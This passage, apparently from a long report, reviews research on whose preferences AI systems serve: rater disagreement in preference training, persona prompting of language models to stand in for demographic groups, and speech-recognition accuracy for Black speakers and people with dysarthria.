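Deciding which group is worst served is also difficult, because the standard formula uses only differences between scores. Developers could add 5 to every score in one group's reward model without changing any of its predictions, but that group would then look better off than the rest. They need another way to compare satisfaction between groups, and choosing one is partly a moral decision.

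### A model for each person

All the policies in the table are for a model that treats every user alike. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that models should learn each person's preferences, because pooled ratings produce a model for an "average user" who resembles nobody in particular. A developer could store a small set of extra parameters for each person, or put a summary of the person's preferences into the prompt. In the 80/20 example, everyone could then get the answer they want.

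Gârbacea accepts that personal models could trap people in filter bubbles or learn to manipulate them, and proposes safety limits that no individual's preferences can override. A new user also has no history, so their first conversations still follow the norm.

Personalising by group label is riskier than learning from a person's own choices, because it involves guessing what that person wants. Wohn and colleagues found that models gave more cautious social advice to users who said they were autistic, whether or not a particular user would want it. Researchers can study learning from individual choices with the detailed profiles and ratings in PRISM, and *PRISM-X* (2026) uses them for experiments on tuning models to individuals.

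### What raters are for

Whether the 20% who prefer B have a legitimate complaint depends on why the developers asked them. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers treat raters in three ways, usually without saying which. Raters may extend the developers' judgement to cases the developers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how a model should behave.

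| Role of the raters | Whom to recruit | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | As error |
| Give evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Usually as error |
| Give evidence about a community's views | A representative sample | As part of the finding |
| Exercise authority | A random or representative sample | As a conflict to settle fairly |

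When OpenAI's researchers built InstructGPT in 2022, they openly used raters to extend their own judgement. They wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", and they counted it against applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. The complaint should be that the researchers' preferences ended up governing a product for everyone, rather than that the raters didn't represent the public, since the raters were standing in for the researchers. In the same year, Anthropic's researchers let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. Coyne classes this as treating raters as evidence.

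If raters provide evidence about harm, a minority's judgement can deserve more weight than its share of the raters. Suppose 99 sighted raters approve an answer and one blind rater notices that nobody could follow it without seeing the picture. A majority vote would discard the only informed opinion. The same reasoning supports giving autistic annotators extra weight on anti-autistic language. For this purpose, having enough variety among raters to catch different harms matters more than matching the population's proportions.

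If raters have authority, they act like a small legislature, and everyone may have reason to accept the result of a fair vote. Coyne notes that majority rule is easier to defend when the people who lose one vote have a chance of winning others. That defence is weak for a group that prefers an unusual style of communication, because its members could lose on almost every question about how a chatbot should talk.

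Coyne recommends using knowledge to settle questions about medical dosages, a survey of community standards for offensiveness, and something like a democratic vote for political controversy. Coyne would leave style largely to the designers, partly because a company has a right to decide how its own product sounds.

That allocation is hard on the people with the strongest interest in style. Many of the complaints about cognitive style are about how blunt or cushioned an answer should be. A company could reasonably defend its right to a house style if dissatisfied users could easily find a product with a different one. But Zhang and colleagues found that 21 models had much the same values, and if their styles are equally alike, switching won't help.

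### Do ratings record preferences at all?

Every method so far assumes that raters have preferences to record. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, doubt that they always do. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions they have no opinion on, and that their answers change with the wording. In the PRISM data, one person gave the same exchange, a "Hello" followed by an offer of help, ratings of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

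The researchers also examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI model were. For three pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words, a person's two ratings differed by more than 15 points out of 100 in 29% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a more technical wording of the same request.

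Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The consistent raters also judged requests more harshly, by 13 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistency biases the results towards leniency. The scale may explain some of this gap, since a strict rater who gives almost every request 100 can't be inconsistent. A filter for consistency would then favour strict raters, whether or not their judgements were more sincere. It wouldn't simply exclude one demographic group, though, because raters' backgrounds and politics explained almost none of the inconsistency.

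The same rating totals can have different causes, and the difference matters for minorities. If 80 ratings in 100 favour A over B, four people in five may always want A while one in five always wants B. Or everyone may prefer A but pick B a fifth of the time out of haste or indifference. A model that always gives A fails a fifth of its users in the first case and nobody in the second. The standard formula gives the same score difference in both cases.

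Developers could repeat a few questions later to find out whether the people who chose B have a settled preference or were clicking carelessly. Ghafouri and colleagues consider this check affordable. If the preference is settled, nearly all of those people will choose B again, but if they were clicking carelessly, only about one in five will.

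## Models asked to speak for a group

Recruiting raters or survey respondents from a small group is slow and expensive, so some researchers and companies ask a language model to answer in the group's place. In this method, called persona prompting, they tell the model to reply as, for example, a Black woman or a 70-year-old Pole, and use its replies as if people had given them. Persona prompting also tests what the model learned. If the model learned a group's views, it should give each answer about as often as the group's members do. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because the views may be missing from the training data, or the model may have learned them but not produce them.

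### Scoring the match

The usual test borrows questions from an opinion poll. Researchers put a multiple-choice question to a model, record the probability it gives each option, and compare those probabilities with the percentages of people who chose each one. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, scored the result as

match = 1 − W/(N − 1),

averaged over all the questions, where N is the number of options. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest amount of probability that would have to move to turn one set of percentages into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it moves along the scale. A perfect match scores 1. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" loses less than one that answers "not at all".

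If 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a group choose the first, second, third and fourth options, the running totals after the first three options are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. For a model that always picks the first option, they are 1, 1 and 1. The differences are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to W = 1, so the match is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67.

| Model's answers | W | Match |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% (always the group's favourite) | 1.00 | 0.67 |
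| 25% for each option (a random guess) | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 50%, 30%, 15%, 5% | 0.25 | 0.92 |

Random guessing scores higher here than always giving the group's most common answer. A low score can therefore mean that a model attributes the wrong opinions to the group, or the right ones with too little variety. A model can also score fairly high without any information about the group. For example, *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared the percentages stated by Olmo 3.1 32B with survey results from 66 countries and regions. Mongolia had the second-best match, even though the model was trained on almost no Mongolian text. This was because Mongolians' answers were spread almost evenly across the options.

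### From 2023 to current models

Santurkar's team asked nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 questions from the Pew Research Center's American polls, and compared their answers with those of 60 groups. Every group's answers were closer to those of the American public as a whole than any model's were. Untuned models came closest to people with lower incomes and moderate views, while OpenAI's tuned models leaned towards liberal, well-educated and well-off people. Davinci, an untuned model, had a match of 0.80 with people earning under $30,000 and 0.78 with people earning $100,000 or more. For text-davinci-003, a tuned model, the figures were 0.69 and 0.71.

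Some of that fall reflects a lack of variety in the answers rather than wrong opinions, since text-davinci-003 typically gave one option more than 99% of the probability. Telling the models which group to speak for improved the match by about the same amount for most groups, so the models still matched some groups better than others.

Those models are long obsolete. Newer ones can describe a group's opinions fairly well, but are often worse at answering as its members would. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested both abilities with 59 questions about the economy. They either asked models to state the percentages for a group, or had them answer many times as individual members and counted the answers. The table gives the error as the share of probability placed on the wrong options.

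| Model | Error when stating percentages | Error when answering as individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, untuned | 0.236 | 0.263 |
| Qwen3 14B, tuned | 0.213 | 0.458 |
| Olmo 3 32B, untuned | 0.223 | 0.274 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, tuned | 0.185 | 0.427 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, tuned | 0.142 | not tested |

When the tuned models answered as individuals, their error was much larger than the 0.271 that would result from giving every option an equal share. They also exaggerated the differences between groups to about twice their real size, while the untuned models shrank them to about 70%.

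Some 2026 models even get the direction of a difference between groups wrong. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (Li, Rettinger and Beyer, 2026) compared models' answers with a survey from France, Italy, Poland and Sweden, in which adults under 35 were lonelier than those aged 65 or over in every country. On a loneliness scale from 3 to 9, younger Italians averaged 5.09 and older ones 4.19, but Mistral Small 4's answers for older Italians averaged 6.03. Mistral Small 4 reversed the age gap in three countries and GPT-5.6 Terra reversed it in two, mostly because they overestimated older people's loneliness. DeepSeek V4 Flash got the direction right in all four countries but underestimated loneliness in both age groups.

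Terra had learned more about pensioners' views than its simulated pensioners showed. In France, the real gap was 1.00 points. Terra produced a gap of 0.23 when it answered as individuals and 0.95 when it estimated the distribution directly. A model can therefore learn a group's views in training and still fail to reproduce them when it answers as members of that group.

### Naming the rater's group

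Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, looked for the stage of training at which such errors arise. They had 23 open models rate 7,210 texts for politeness, intimacy or offensiveness on a five-point scale. They already had ratings of the same texts from 971 people who had reported their gender, age, race and education. Each model rated the texts once without a profile and again as a member of a named group. The models included 11 pairs of the same model before and after instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests.

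One text was an angry comment about laws on women's bodies. Four men and four women had rated it. Both groups' ratings averaged 2.5, but the women disagreed with each other far more.

| Raters | 1 (not offensive) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (very offensive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Women | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Llama 70B, no profile | 0% | 7% | 40% | 52% | 1% |
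| Llama 70B as a man | 12% | 46% | 28% | 13% | 1% |
| Llama 70B as a woman | 84% | 13% | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Naming the group raised the match with men from 0.76 to 0.91, but the match with women only from 0.64 to 0.67. With four raters in a group, each person accounts for 25 percentage points, so a single text is not enough to draw conclusions from. The findings are based on averages over thousands of texts.

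Without a profile, the models generally matched White raters better than Black or Asian ones. In the tuned models, naming the group improved predictions for White raters and for men but worsened them for Black raters and for women. The match with Black raters fell by 0.033 across the three tasks and by 0.074 on offensiveness. The largest drop was 0.087, for Black women on offensiveness, which is equivalent to moving about 35% of the predicted ratings one step further from those of real Black women. Naming a minority group did not worsen predictions on politeness.

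The untuned models improved for nearly every group on all three tasks. The tuned models' gains for some groups nearly cancelled out their losses for others, so an average over groups would have hidden the harm.

### Why the later training is the likelier cause

Both models in a pair learned from the same original corpus. If a shortage of Black women's writing in that corpus were enough to make the profile harmful, the profile should have been harmful with the untuned model too. The harm appears only after tuning, so something in the later training probably caused it.

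The next table shows how far each group's actual offensiveness ratings were from the average of all raters, and how far naming the group moved the models' ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Group | Real difference | Shift in untuned models | Shift in tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black raters | +0.052 | +0.005 | +0.080 |
| Women | +0.003 | −0.026 | +0.039 |
| White raters | −0.018 | −0.070 | −0.026 |
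| Men | +0.006 | −0.044 | −0.004 |

The tuned models exaggerated how offensive Black raters found the texts, and they portrayed women as more easily offended than average, although women's actual ratings were almost exactly average. Occhipinti and colleagues reasonably call this a stereotype.

However, the untuned models' improvement isn't good evidence that they had learned each group's views. They overestimated offensiveness to begin with, and adding most profiles lowered their ratings, bringing them closer to those of people in general. Similarly, the models underestimated politeness, and naming a group tended to improve the match by raising their ratings. But only 5 of 11 profiles moved the politeness ratings in the direction in which the group really differed.

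The experiment also doesn't rule out the original corpus as a cause. Models already matched White raters more closely before tuning, and the average gap between White and Black raters fell from 0.089 before tuning to 0.047 after it. Uneven numbers of raters inflated these gaps, but the order of the groups held for most models when the researchers corrected for that. The corpus may therefore have shaped the models' default answers, while tuning changed how they respond when a prompt names a group. Tuning also has several stages, and comparing only the first and last versions of a model can't show which stage is responsible.

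### Groups with too little variety

A model can get a group's most common answer right and still make its members seem more alike than they are. Wang and colleagues compared four models from 2023 with 3,200 people across 16 identities, collecting 100 answers to each question for each identity. The models' answers were less varied than people's for nearly every identity, by nearly every measure. When asked about life as a non-binary American, the models often complained that other people ignored their pronouns. Real participants gave more complicated accounts, including one from a person who used two sets of pronouns. Raising GPT-4's temperature didn't solve the problem, because its answers turned to nonsense before their meanings became as varied as people's.

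Wang and colleagues, like Sourati and colleagues, blame the training objective for models' overly uniform answers, but tuning is probably a larger cause. In Grief-Albert and colleagues' experiment, tuned models' answers were 8 to 14 times as similar as untuned models', measured by word pairs. Safety training can't be the whole explanation, however, because one of the four models Wang and colleagues tested had learned from conversations with the moralising answers removed, and its answers were also too uniform.

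Wang and colleagues also asked people to imitate groups they didn't belong to. When asked what life is like for a group, the models gave answers significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision and 16 of 24 for non-binary people. The figure was highest for White people, at 23 of 24, possibly because White Americans seldom mention their own race, so much of the text about being White comes from others. Models can therefore misrepresent a majority too, although a majority has many other ways to be heard.

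The wording of the prompt affects how models portray a group. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) had five tuned models write self-descriptions for 15 combinations of race and gender. Those for non-binary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas were the most stereotyped and least varied. Words such as "resilience" and "strength" distinguished the Black personas, and up to 10.5% of the texts for Hispanic personas weren't in English, although every prompt was. The results improved when the prompt introduced the persona through an interview, or used a title and surname such as "Ms. Garcia" instead of "a Hispanic woman". Wang and colleagues found that names helped with Black personas too, perhaps because a name often appears beside text that its owner wrote. But some names that are common among Black Americans led the models to describe people living in France.

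On survey questions, Lutz and colleagues found that Black personas matched best and White personas worst, the reverse of the pattern for offensiveness. The group a model serves worst therefore depends on the task, so a company can't assume that a persona that works for one task will work for another.

### Training on a group's own posts

If persona prompting brings out a stereotype, training on what members of the group wrote might work better. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches using Phi-3, a small Microsoft model. They gave one version a persona prompt. The other, OpinionGPT, had an add-on for each group, trained on posts from Reddit forums such as one where people ask Germans questions. Both answered 193 questions from the World Values Survey for ten groups defined by gender, age, region or politics.

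OpinionGPT's answers were closer to people's real answers for eight of the ten groups. They were also more varied, often more than people's, while persona prompting made answers less varied than with no persona. This is one of the few experiments in which training on a group's own writing changed how a language model portrayed that group. However, it lacks an important control, an add-on trained on posts from a mixture of Reddit users. Random guessing can score well, so some of the improvement may have come from more varied answers rather than from knowledge of the group, and the control would have shown how much.

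Comparing a model's answers with a group's one question at a time can also miss errors in how the answers are linked. Suppose half of a population wants higher taxes and half wants more money for schools. If the same people want both, 50% would support a school tax. If the two opinions are unrelated, only 25% want both, and if they are opposed, nobody does. A model could match the answers to each question perfectly in all three cases and still badly mislead a government planning a school tax.

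Williams and colleagues tested such links between groups, for example whether the groups that value family most also have the most respect for authority. They calculated the correlation between each pair of questions, then measured how closely the models' pattern of correlations matched the human one, with 1 as a perfect score. Two random halves of the human data scored 0.999 against each other. Persona prompting scored 0.158. OpinionGPT, which had matched single answers better, scored slightly lower, at 0.090. Each correlation rests on only ten group averages, though, so a small error in a few of them can change it a lot.

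*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) examined how people's opinions on different issues are related, comparing real Americans with ones simulated by Qwen3.8, Gemma 4 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated among the simulated Americans as among real ones. Political party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the simulated answers as in the real ones. The simulated public included too few people such as Republicans who want strict climate rules or Democrats who want low taxes.

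GPT-6.1 Sol was the most extreme, but it answered all of a persona's questions in one reply, while the other models answered them separately. Having its earlier answers in context may have made it more consistent.

Telling models to avoid stereotypes weakened the correlations, mainly by making the answers more random. With Qwen, personas from this and similar remedies were only 33% to 59% as consistent as real people were when asked the same questions ten days apart. Bang and colleagues instead gave each persona lasting quirks, such as being more conservative on taxes than most people who share its politics. They then adjusted the answers to fit real poll results for each party. At a realistic level of consistency, this reproduced the correlations better than the other methods did, but not as well as a second sample of people. Because the quirks are random, they add variety but don't restore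 views the model failed to learn.

### Training on whole distributions

Developers can also train a model on the percentages themselves, so that it learns to give each option a probability equal to the share of people who chose it. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, did this with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and Santurkar and colleagues' survey questions. On questions not used in training, the trained model's average distance from the American public's answers was 0.13, compared with about 0.22 for the original model.

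Just raising the temperature by the same amount for every question reduced the distance to 0.17, so more than half of the improvement could have come from reducing the model's overconfidence. The rest suggests that the model learned something about opinions that carried over to new questions. Training on one subject nearly always improved answers on others. For example, training on questions about politics improved answers about trust in institutions.

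As a side effect, training on the survey questions lowered the model's scores on a general-knowledge test. When Jo instead trained the model on short answers from the game show *Family Feud*, its general knowledge improved, but it cut about a third of its stories short and told jokes without punchlines.

Jo's target was the whole American public, which leaves open how well the model would represent any one group. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, use a hypothetical case to show that a model can be right about a population and badly wrong about the groups within it. Two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, and 80% of one group and 20% of the other say yes. A model that swaps the two percentages gets the overall 50% exactly right but is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group.

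Training models on the percentage of each group that gave each answer avoids this problem. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes SubPOP, a project that tuned models on survey results broken down by group. The tuning closed 38% to 54% of the gap that prompting left between the models' answers and people's. The researchers also tested it on groups and surveys that were not in the training data. Because the method needs real survey results, it can extend polling but can't replace it.

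### When a stand-in is good enough

The best case for using models as stand-ins for people is that they are cheap and sometimes predict well. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites research in which models predicted the results of survey experiments about as accurately as human forecasters. It also reports that simulated people built from interviews did better than those built from demographic details alone. But more data about people doesn't always help. Lee and Perelli (2026), in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, built personas from public records of people's behaviour and found that the personas rarely beat a plain demographic description, mainly because the records came from a different population.

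Wang and colleagues accept using models as stand-ins for people for some purposes, such as trying out a questionnaire or sparing people distressing material. A designer who only wants a wide range of reactions to a product doesn't need to specify a persona's race or gender. In Wang and colleagues' tests, personas with invented hobbies and pets produced at least as much variety as demographic ones.

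One objection to replacing human respondents with models is moral. Others have often spoken for disabled people, and researchers have studied blindness by blindfolding sighted people. On this view, a simulated blind respondent is another case of speaking for disabled people, even if its answers become more accurate.

A company might ask a tuned model to give ratings "as a Black woman" to make its preference data more diverse. The model's offensiveness ratings would be further from those of real Black women than if it had been given no profile, and the next model would learn from them. Collecting ratings from a wider range of people avoids this problem.

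Models can also distort what people have actually said. Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Story Gets Told?*, had models summarise interviews with Americans about their lives. One Black interviewee described growing up with few positive encounters with white people, and a model summarised this as "hatred for white people". A researcher who read only the summaries would have had no reason to doubt that description.

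Anyone who uses a model as a stand-in for a group needs real answers from that group to check it against, and these are scarce for small groups. The main sample in Li and colleagues' loneliness study had only 98 usable respondents aged 65 or over in Poland, even though older Poles are not a small group. Mistakes would be hardest to detect for the smallest groups, where stand-ins would save the most money.

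## Speech recognition: collecting the missing voices

Speech recognition is one of the few areas where companies have paid to collect a group's missing data on a large scale. Speech recognition programs learn from recordings paired with transcripts, and until recently very few of those recordings came from people with a disease or disability that affects their speech. By September 2025, about 2,000 such people had recorded themselves for a project at the University of Illinois. Researchers can now compare a program's errors before and after training it on those recordings.

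### Word error rate

The usual score for a transcript is its word error rate:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N.

S is the number of words the program replaced with a wrong one, D is the number it left out, I is the number it added, and N is the number of words the speaker said. Suppose somebody asks "How do you spell exercise", which has five words. If the program writes "how to spell exercise", it has replaced "do" with "to" and left out "you", so the rate is 2/5, or 40%. If it writes "how do you feel exercise", one word is wrong and the rate is 20%.

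A transcript can have a lower word error rate than another and still be less useful. In *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge*, Zheng, Phukon and colleagues (2025) also score transcripts on how much of the meaning survives. In their example, "how do you feel exercise" has a lower error rate than "how to spell exercise" but scores 42 out of 100 for meaning, compared with 90. Across the 29 systems they compared, though, the two measures gave nearly the same ranking. Some researchers count wrong characters instead of wrong words, which usually gives a lower figure because a wrong word often has some of the right letters.

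### The gap between Black and white speakers

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on 19.8 hours of interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. It was highest for Black men, at 41%. More than half the words were wrong, which could make a transcript unusable, in 23% of the Black speakers' clips and 1.6% of the white speakers'.

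The Black and white speakers' interviews came from different collections, so recording quality could explain some of the gap, though probably not most of it. Within the collection of Black speakers, the median error rate was 38% in Princeville, North Carolina, but 20% in Rochester, New York, close to the 18% for white speakers in Sacramento. The Rochester speakers also used the fewest features of African American Language.

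Koenecke and colleagues attributed the gap to pronunciation rather than grammar or vocabulary. The gap was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases, and language models were no worse at predicting the Black speakers' words. The team recommended training on more varied recordings, including African American Language.

*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026), the best recent comparison, tested nine downloadable models on Americans reading the same sentences. Black speakers had the highest error rate with every model. The most accurate model, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, got 8.5% of words wrong for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers. That gap is much smaller in percentage points than the one in 2020, but the ratio is larger, at three to one instead of just under two to one. Reading aloud is easier to transcribe than an interview, so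 comparing the two gaps doesn't measure how much progress developers have made. With OpenAI's Whisper large-v3, the difference (10.2% and 9.4%) was within the margin of error.

Recent figures for commercial systems are harder to find. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports error rates of 20% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers, but its tests date from 2022 and covered four speakers from each group.

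Bigger training sets haven't reliably closed such gaps. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems from 2021 to 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, they compared a standard American or British accent with the accent the systems transcribed worst. The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight. Most of the accents were those of second-language English speakers, so this isn't direct evidence about African American Language. The gaps may persist partly because developers seldom check for them. Of 61 evaluations in the systems' own technical reports, only 12 took any account of accents.

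### The Speech Accessibility Project

Dysarthria is slurred, weak or slow speech caused by damage to the nerves or muscles used in speaking. Zheng and colleagues report that from 2008 to 2023 the largest suitable public collection of such speech in English held 22 hours from 16 people. Over the same period, the best error rates fell to a fifth of their earlier level for people without dysarthria, but only to a third for people with it.

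The University of Illinois set up the Speech Accessibility Project to fill the gap, with money from Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. It began with Parkinson's disease and then added amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS, which gradually destroys the nerves that control movement), cerebral palsy, Down syndrome and stroke.

Participants record at home on their own devices, with help from a mentor. According to the Speech Accessibility Project's *Frequently asked questions*, they read sentences aloud and answer questions such as "How would you spend a rainy day?" They receive $60 in Amazon gift codes after every 200 recordings, up to $180, and a caregiver who helps can earn up to $90. Lingraphica's *Share Your Voice with the Speech Accessibility Project*, an appeal to people who have had a stroke, estimates that the 600 recordings take about seven hours, which works out to roughly $26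 an hour for the participant.

According to the Speech Accessibility Project's *Conduct research through the project*, the current data package contains 1,090 hours of speech from about 1,130 people. The university removes identifying details and gives the sponsors the data first. Anyone else has to submit a one-page proposal and sign an agreement not to share the recordings with outsiders. About 65 organisations use the data and are allowed to develop commercial products with it.

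### Errors before and after training

For a competition in 2025, Zheng and colleagues gave research teams recordings of 369 people to train their models on. They ranked the teams by how accurately their models transcribed 50 other people, using only sentences that didn't appear in the training data. Whisper large-v2, with no extra training, had a word error rate of 17.8%. The best of the 22 teams reached 8.1%. Not all of the improvement came from the recordings, because the winning team also started from a different model, Nvidia's Parakeet, and averaged several trained versions of it.

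The five best systems cut errors from 17.1% to an average of 10.1% for people with Parkinson's disease, and from 16.9% to 7.4% for people with ALS. People with Parkinson's had supplied 73% of the training hours yet gained less. Zheng and colleagues suggest this may be because the ALS speakers in the test were more alike. As in the medical experiments, a group's share of the data poorly predicted how much it would benefit.

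A second competition, in 2026, has a more even mix of conditions. *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, by one team of entrants (Nguyen, Dinh and Phan, 2026), compares the original Parakeet model with their fine-tuned version on people who weren't in its training data. The table gives the percentage of characters each model got wrong.

| Condition | Speakers | Before training | After training | Errors removed |
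|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | 11 | 7.5% | 4.8% | 37% |
| ALS | 10 | 8.6% | 5.0% | 42% |
| Down syndrome | 7 | 14.7% | 7.0% | 52% |
| Cerebral palsy | 9 | 20.4% | 8.5% | 58% |
| Stroke | 4 | 20.6% | 8.6% | 58% |
| All | 41 | 12.2% | 6.1% | 50% |

The figures for single conditions are rough because there are so few speakers. The team also used these 41 people to choose between versions of its model, which makes the results look better than they should. On the competition's hidden test, the same model got 7.9% of characters wrong, still about half the 15.3% error rate of the organisers' baseline.

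To study severity, Nguyen and colleagues sorted 124 new speakers by how many errors Whisper made on their speech. They then compared Parakeet before and after one round of training. The results below are for sentences that weren't in the training data.

| Whisper's character errors | Before training | After training | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 2.4% | 1.9% | 20% |
| 5–15% | 5.6% | 4.0% | 27% |
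| 15–30% | 17.0% | 10.9% | 36% |
| 30% or more | 51.9% | 30.6% | 41% |

The people whose speech was recognised least accurately gained the most, but nearly a third of the characters in their transcripts were still wrong, so many of them probably couldn't rely on the program to write a message.

Training helped far more with familiar sentences. Many participants read the same prompts, such as commands for a digital assistant. For new speakers, training removed 84% of the errors on sentences that other people had read in the training data, and 35% on new sentences. People who mostly give standard commands may therefore benefit much more than people who dictate letters. A test that reuses training sentences can also make a recogniser look much better than it is.

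### Whether ordinary speakers lose accuracy

Nguyen and colleagues trained their model only on the project's recordings, so it could have become worse at ordinary speech, which the competition didn't test. Their comparison also can't separate what the model learned about impaired speech from what it learned about the project's prompts and home microphones.

An experiment at Google deals better with both problems. In *Towards a Single ASR Model That Generalizes to Disordered Speech*, Tobin, Tomanek and Venugopalan (2024) mixed 1,158 hours of disordered speech, from 1,246 people in Google's Project Euphonia collection, into about 100,000 hours of other speech. They kept the data the same and varied the weight of the disordered speech, which determines how often it comes up in training. No speaker or phrase in their test of disordered speech appeared in training. The table gives word error rates.

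| Weight of the new recordings | Mild disorder | Moderate | Severe | Ordinary US English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7% | 29.5% | 48.1% | 13.5% |
| 0.01 | 8.2% | 21.9% | 35.2% | 13.5% |
| 0.1 | 7.3% | 19.6% | 31.3% | 13.5% |
| 1 | 10.3% | 23.1% | 33.8% | 13.5% |
| 10 | 15.1% | 29.8% | 42.6% | 13.6% |

At the best weight, errors fell by about a third at every level of severity and did not rise for ordinary speakers. Errors also fell by 26% in spontaneous conversation by 29 people with disordered speech, so the improvement was not limited to people reading prompts.

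At a weight of 10, results for people with mild disorders were worse than if the model had been trained without the new recordings, probably because it overfit to recordings that came up too often. The best-share formula for medical images can't predict this reversal because it assumes that a larger share means more examples.

Commercial results are harder to check. The Speech Accessibility Project (2025) announced that its data had improved the accuracy of Microsoft's Azure speech service by 18% to 60%, depending on the speaker's disability, but it didn't give the error rates behind those percentages. Microsoft also tests new versions on typical speech to make sure they don't get worse at recognizing it.

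### One model for everyone, or one for each person

A developer can instead adapt a model to one person's recordings. Tobin and colleagues compared the two approaches on a small model. Its word error rate was 38.2% at first, 26.4% after training on disordered speech pooled from all speakers, and 11.3% after training on the individual user's speech. Pooled training achieved 44% of the improvement that personal training did. A much larger model with pooled training reached 17.5%, still well above the rate for the small personal models.

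For simple commands, a personal model may need very little data. In *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition Trained on Small Disordered Speech Datasets*, Tobin and Tomanek (2021) built models for 195 people with disordered speech and set a target error rate for controlling devices at home. With three to four minutes of recordings, 63% of the models met the target, rising to 79% with 18 to 20 minutes.

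Conversation is much harder to recognize. *How People Living With Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis Use Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition* describes Pam, who recorded 3,707 phrases for a personal model. The app rated the model's accuracy as "medium", meaning an error rate of 15% to 35%. But when a researcher checked the captions of Pam's conversations, the error rate was between 38% and 53%. Names were a particular problem, and recording 50 of them separately helped.

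Personal models also require users to record their own speech. Tobin and colleagues point out that recording may be hardest for people whose condition affects their stamina, dexterity, thinking or reading, and that a personal model can become less accurate over time. This is a particular concern with ALS, because the user's speech keeps changing. A pooled model works from the first day, so it is a sensible default, with personal training for those who need more and can manage the recording.

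### People and conditions outside the collection

The tests of pooled models used new speakers, but those speakers had joined the same kind of project as the people in the training data. Lingraphica asks for people who can follow basic instructions, read or repeat simple sentences, and get online, which excludes some people with the most severe impairments. *Augmenting Dysarthric Speech Severity Assessment with MOS Supervision* (2026) found that speech therapists gave most of the rated recordings in the 2025 competition data the mildest score for intelligibility. The average gain may therefore be a poor guide to the gain for people who are hardest to understand.

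There is less evidence about other conditions. Rachid Riad of Callyope, a French company that entered the 2025 competition, told the Speech Accessibility Project (2025) that the data had also improved recognition on the company's own recordings, which cover several languages and conditions. Riad gave no figures in that account. A stricter test would leave one condition out of the training data and then measure errors for people who have it.

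A speech recogniser that works well for people with one disease may work poorly for people with a similar one. In *Automated analysis of spoken language differentiates multiple system atrophy from Parkinson's disease*, a recogniser had a word error rate below 15% for people with Parkinson's, but 37.9% for people with multiple system atrophy, a rarer disease with some of the same symptoms.

### Stuttering

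It isn't obvious what counts as a correct transcript of stuttered speech. If someone says "I I I want water" and the program writes "I want water", it has left out two of the five words spoken, an error rate of 40%, but has written exactly what the speaker meant to say. A speech therapist might need the repetitions, while someone dictating an email would probably want the program to drop them.

Zheng and colleagues scored each transcript against both the full and the cleaned-up version and kept the lower error rate. This is fair to systems built for different purposes, but it doesn't show whether users could choose which version they get. Whisper tends to leave repetitions out. Its transcripts were closer to the cleaned-up version in 11.9% of cases, closer to the full version in 3.5%, and equally close to both in the rest.

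Pauses may matter too, since some people who stutter fall silent in the middle of a sentence. When Ginjala and colleagues inserted silence into recordings, errors rose steadily with the length of the silence for Whisper and the Granite models, but hardly at all for Qwen3-ASR and Canary-Qwen. The speech wasn't stuttered, so this only hints that the choice of model could matter as well as the data.

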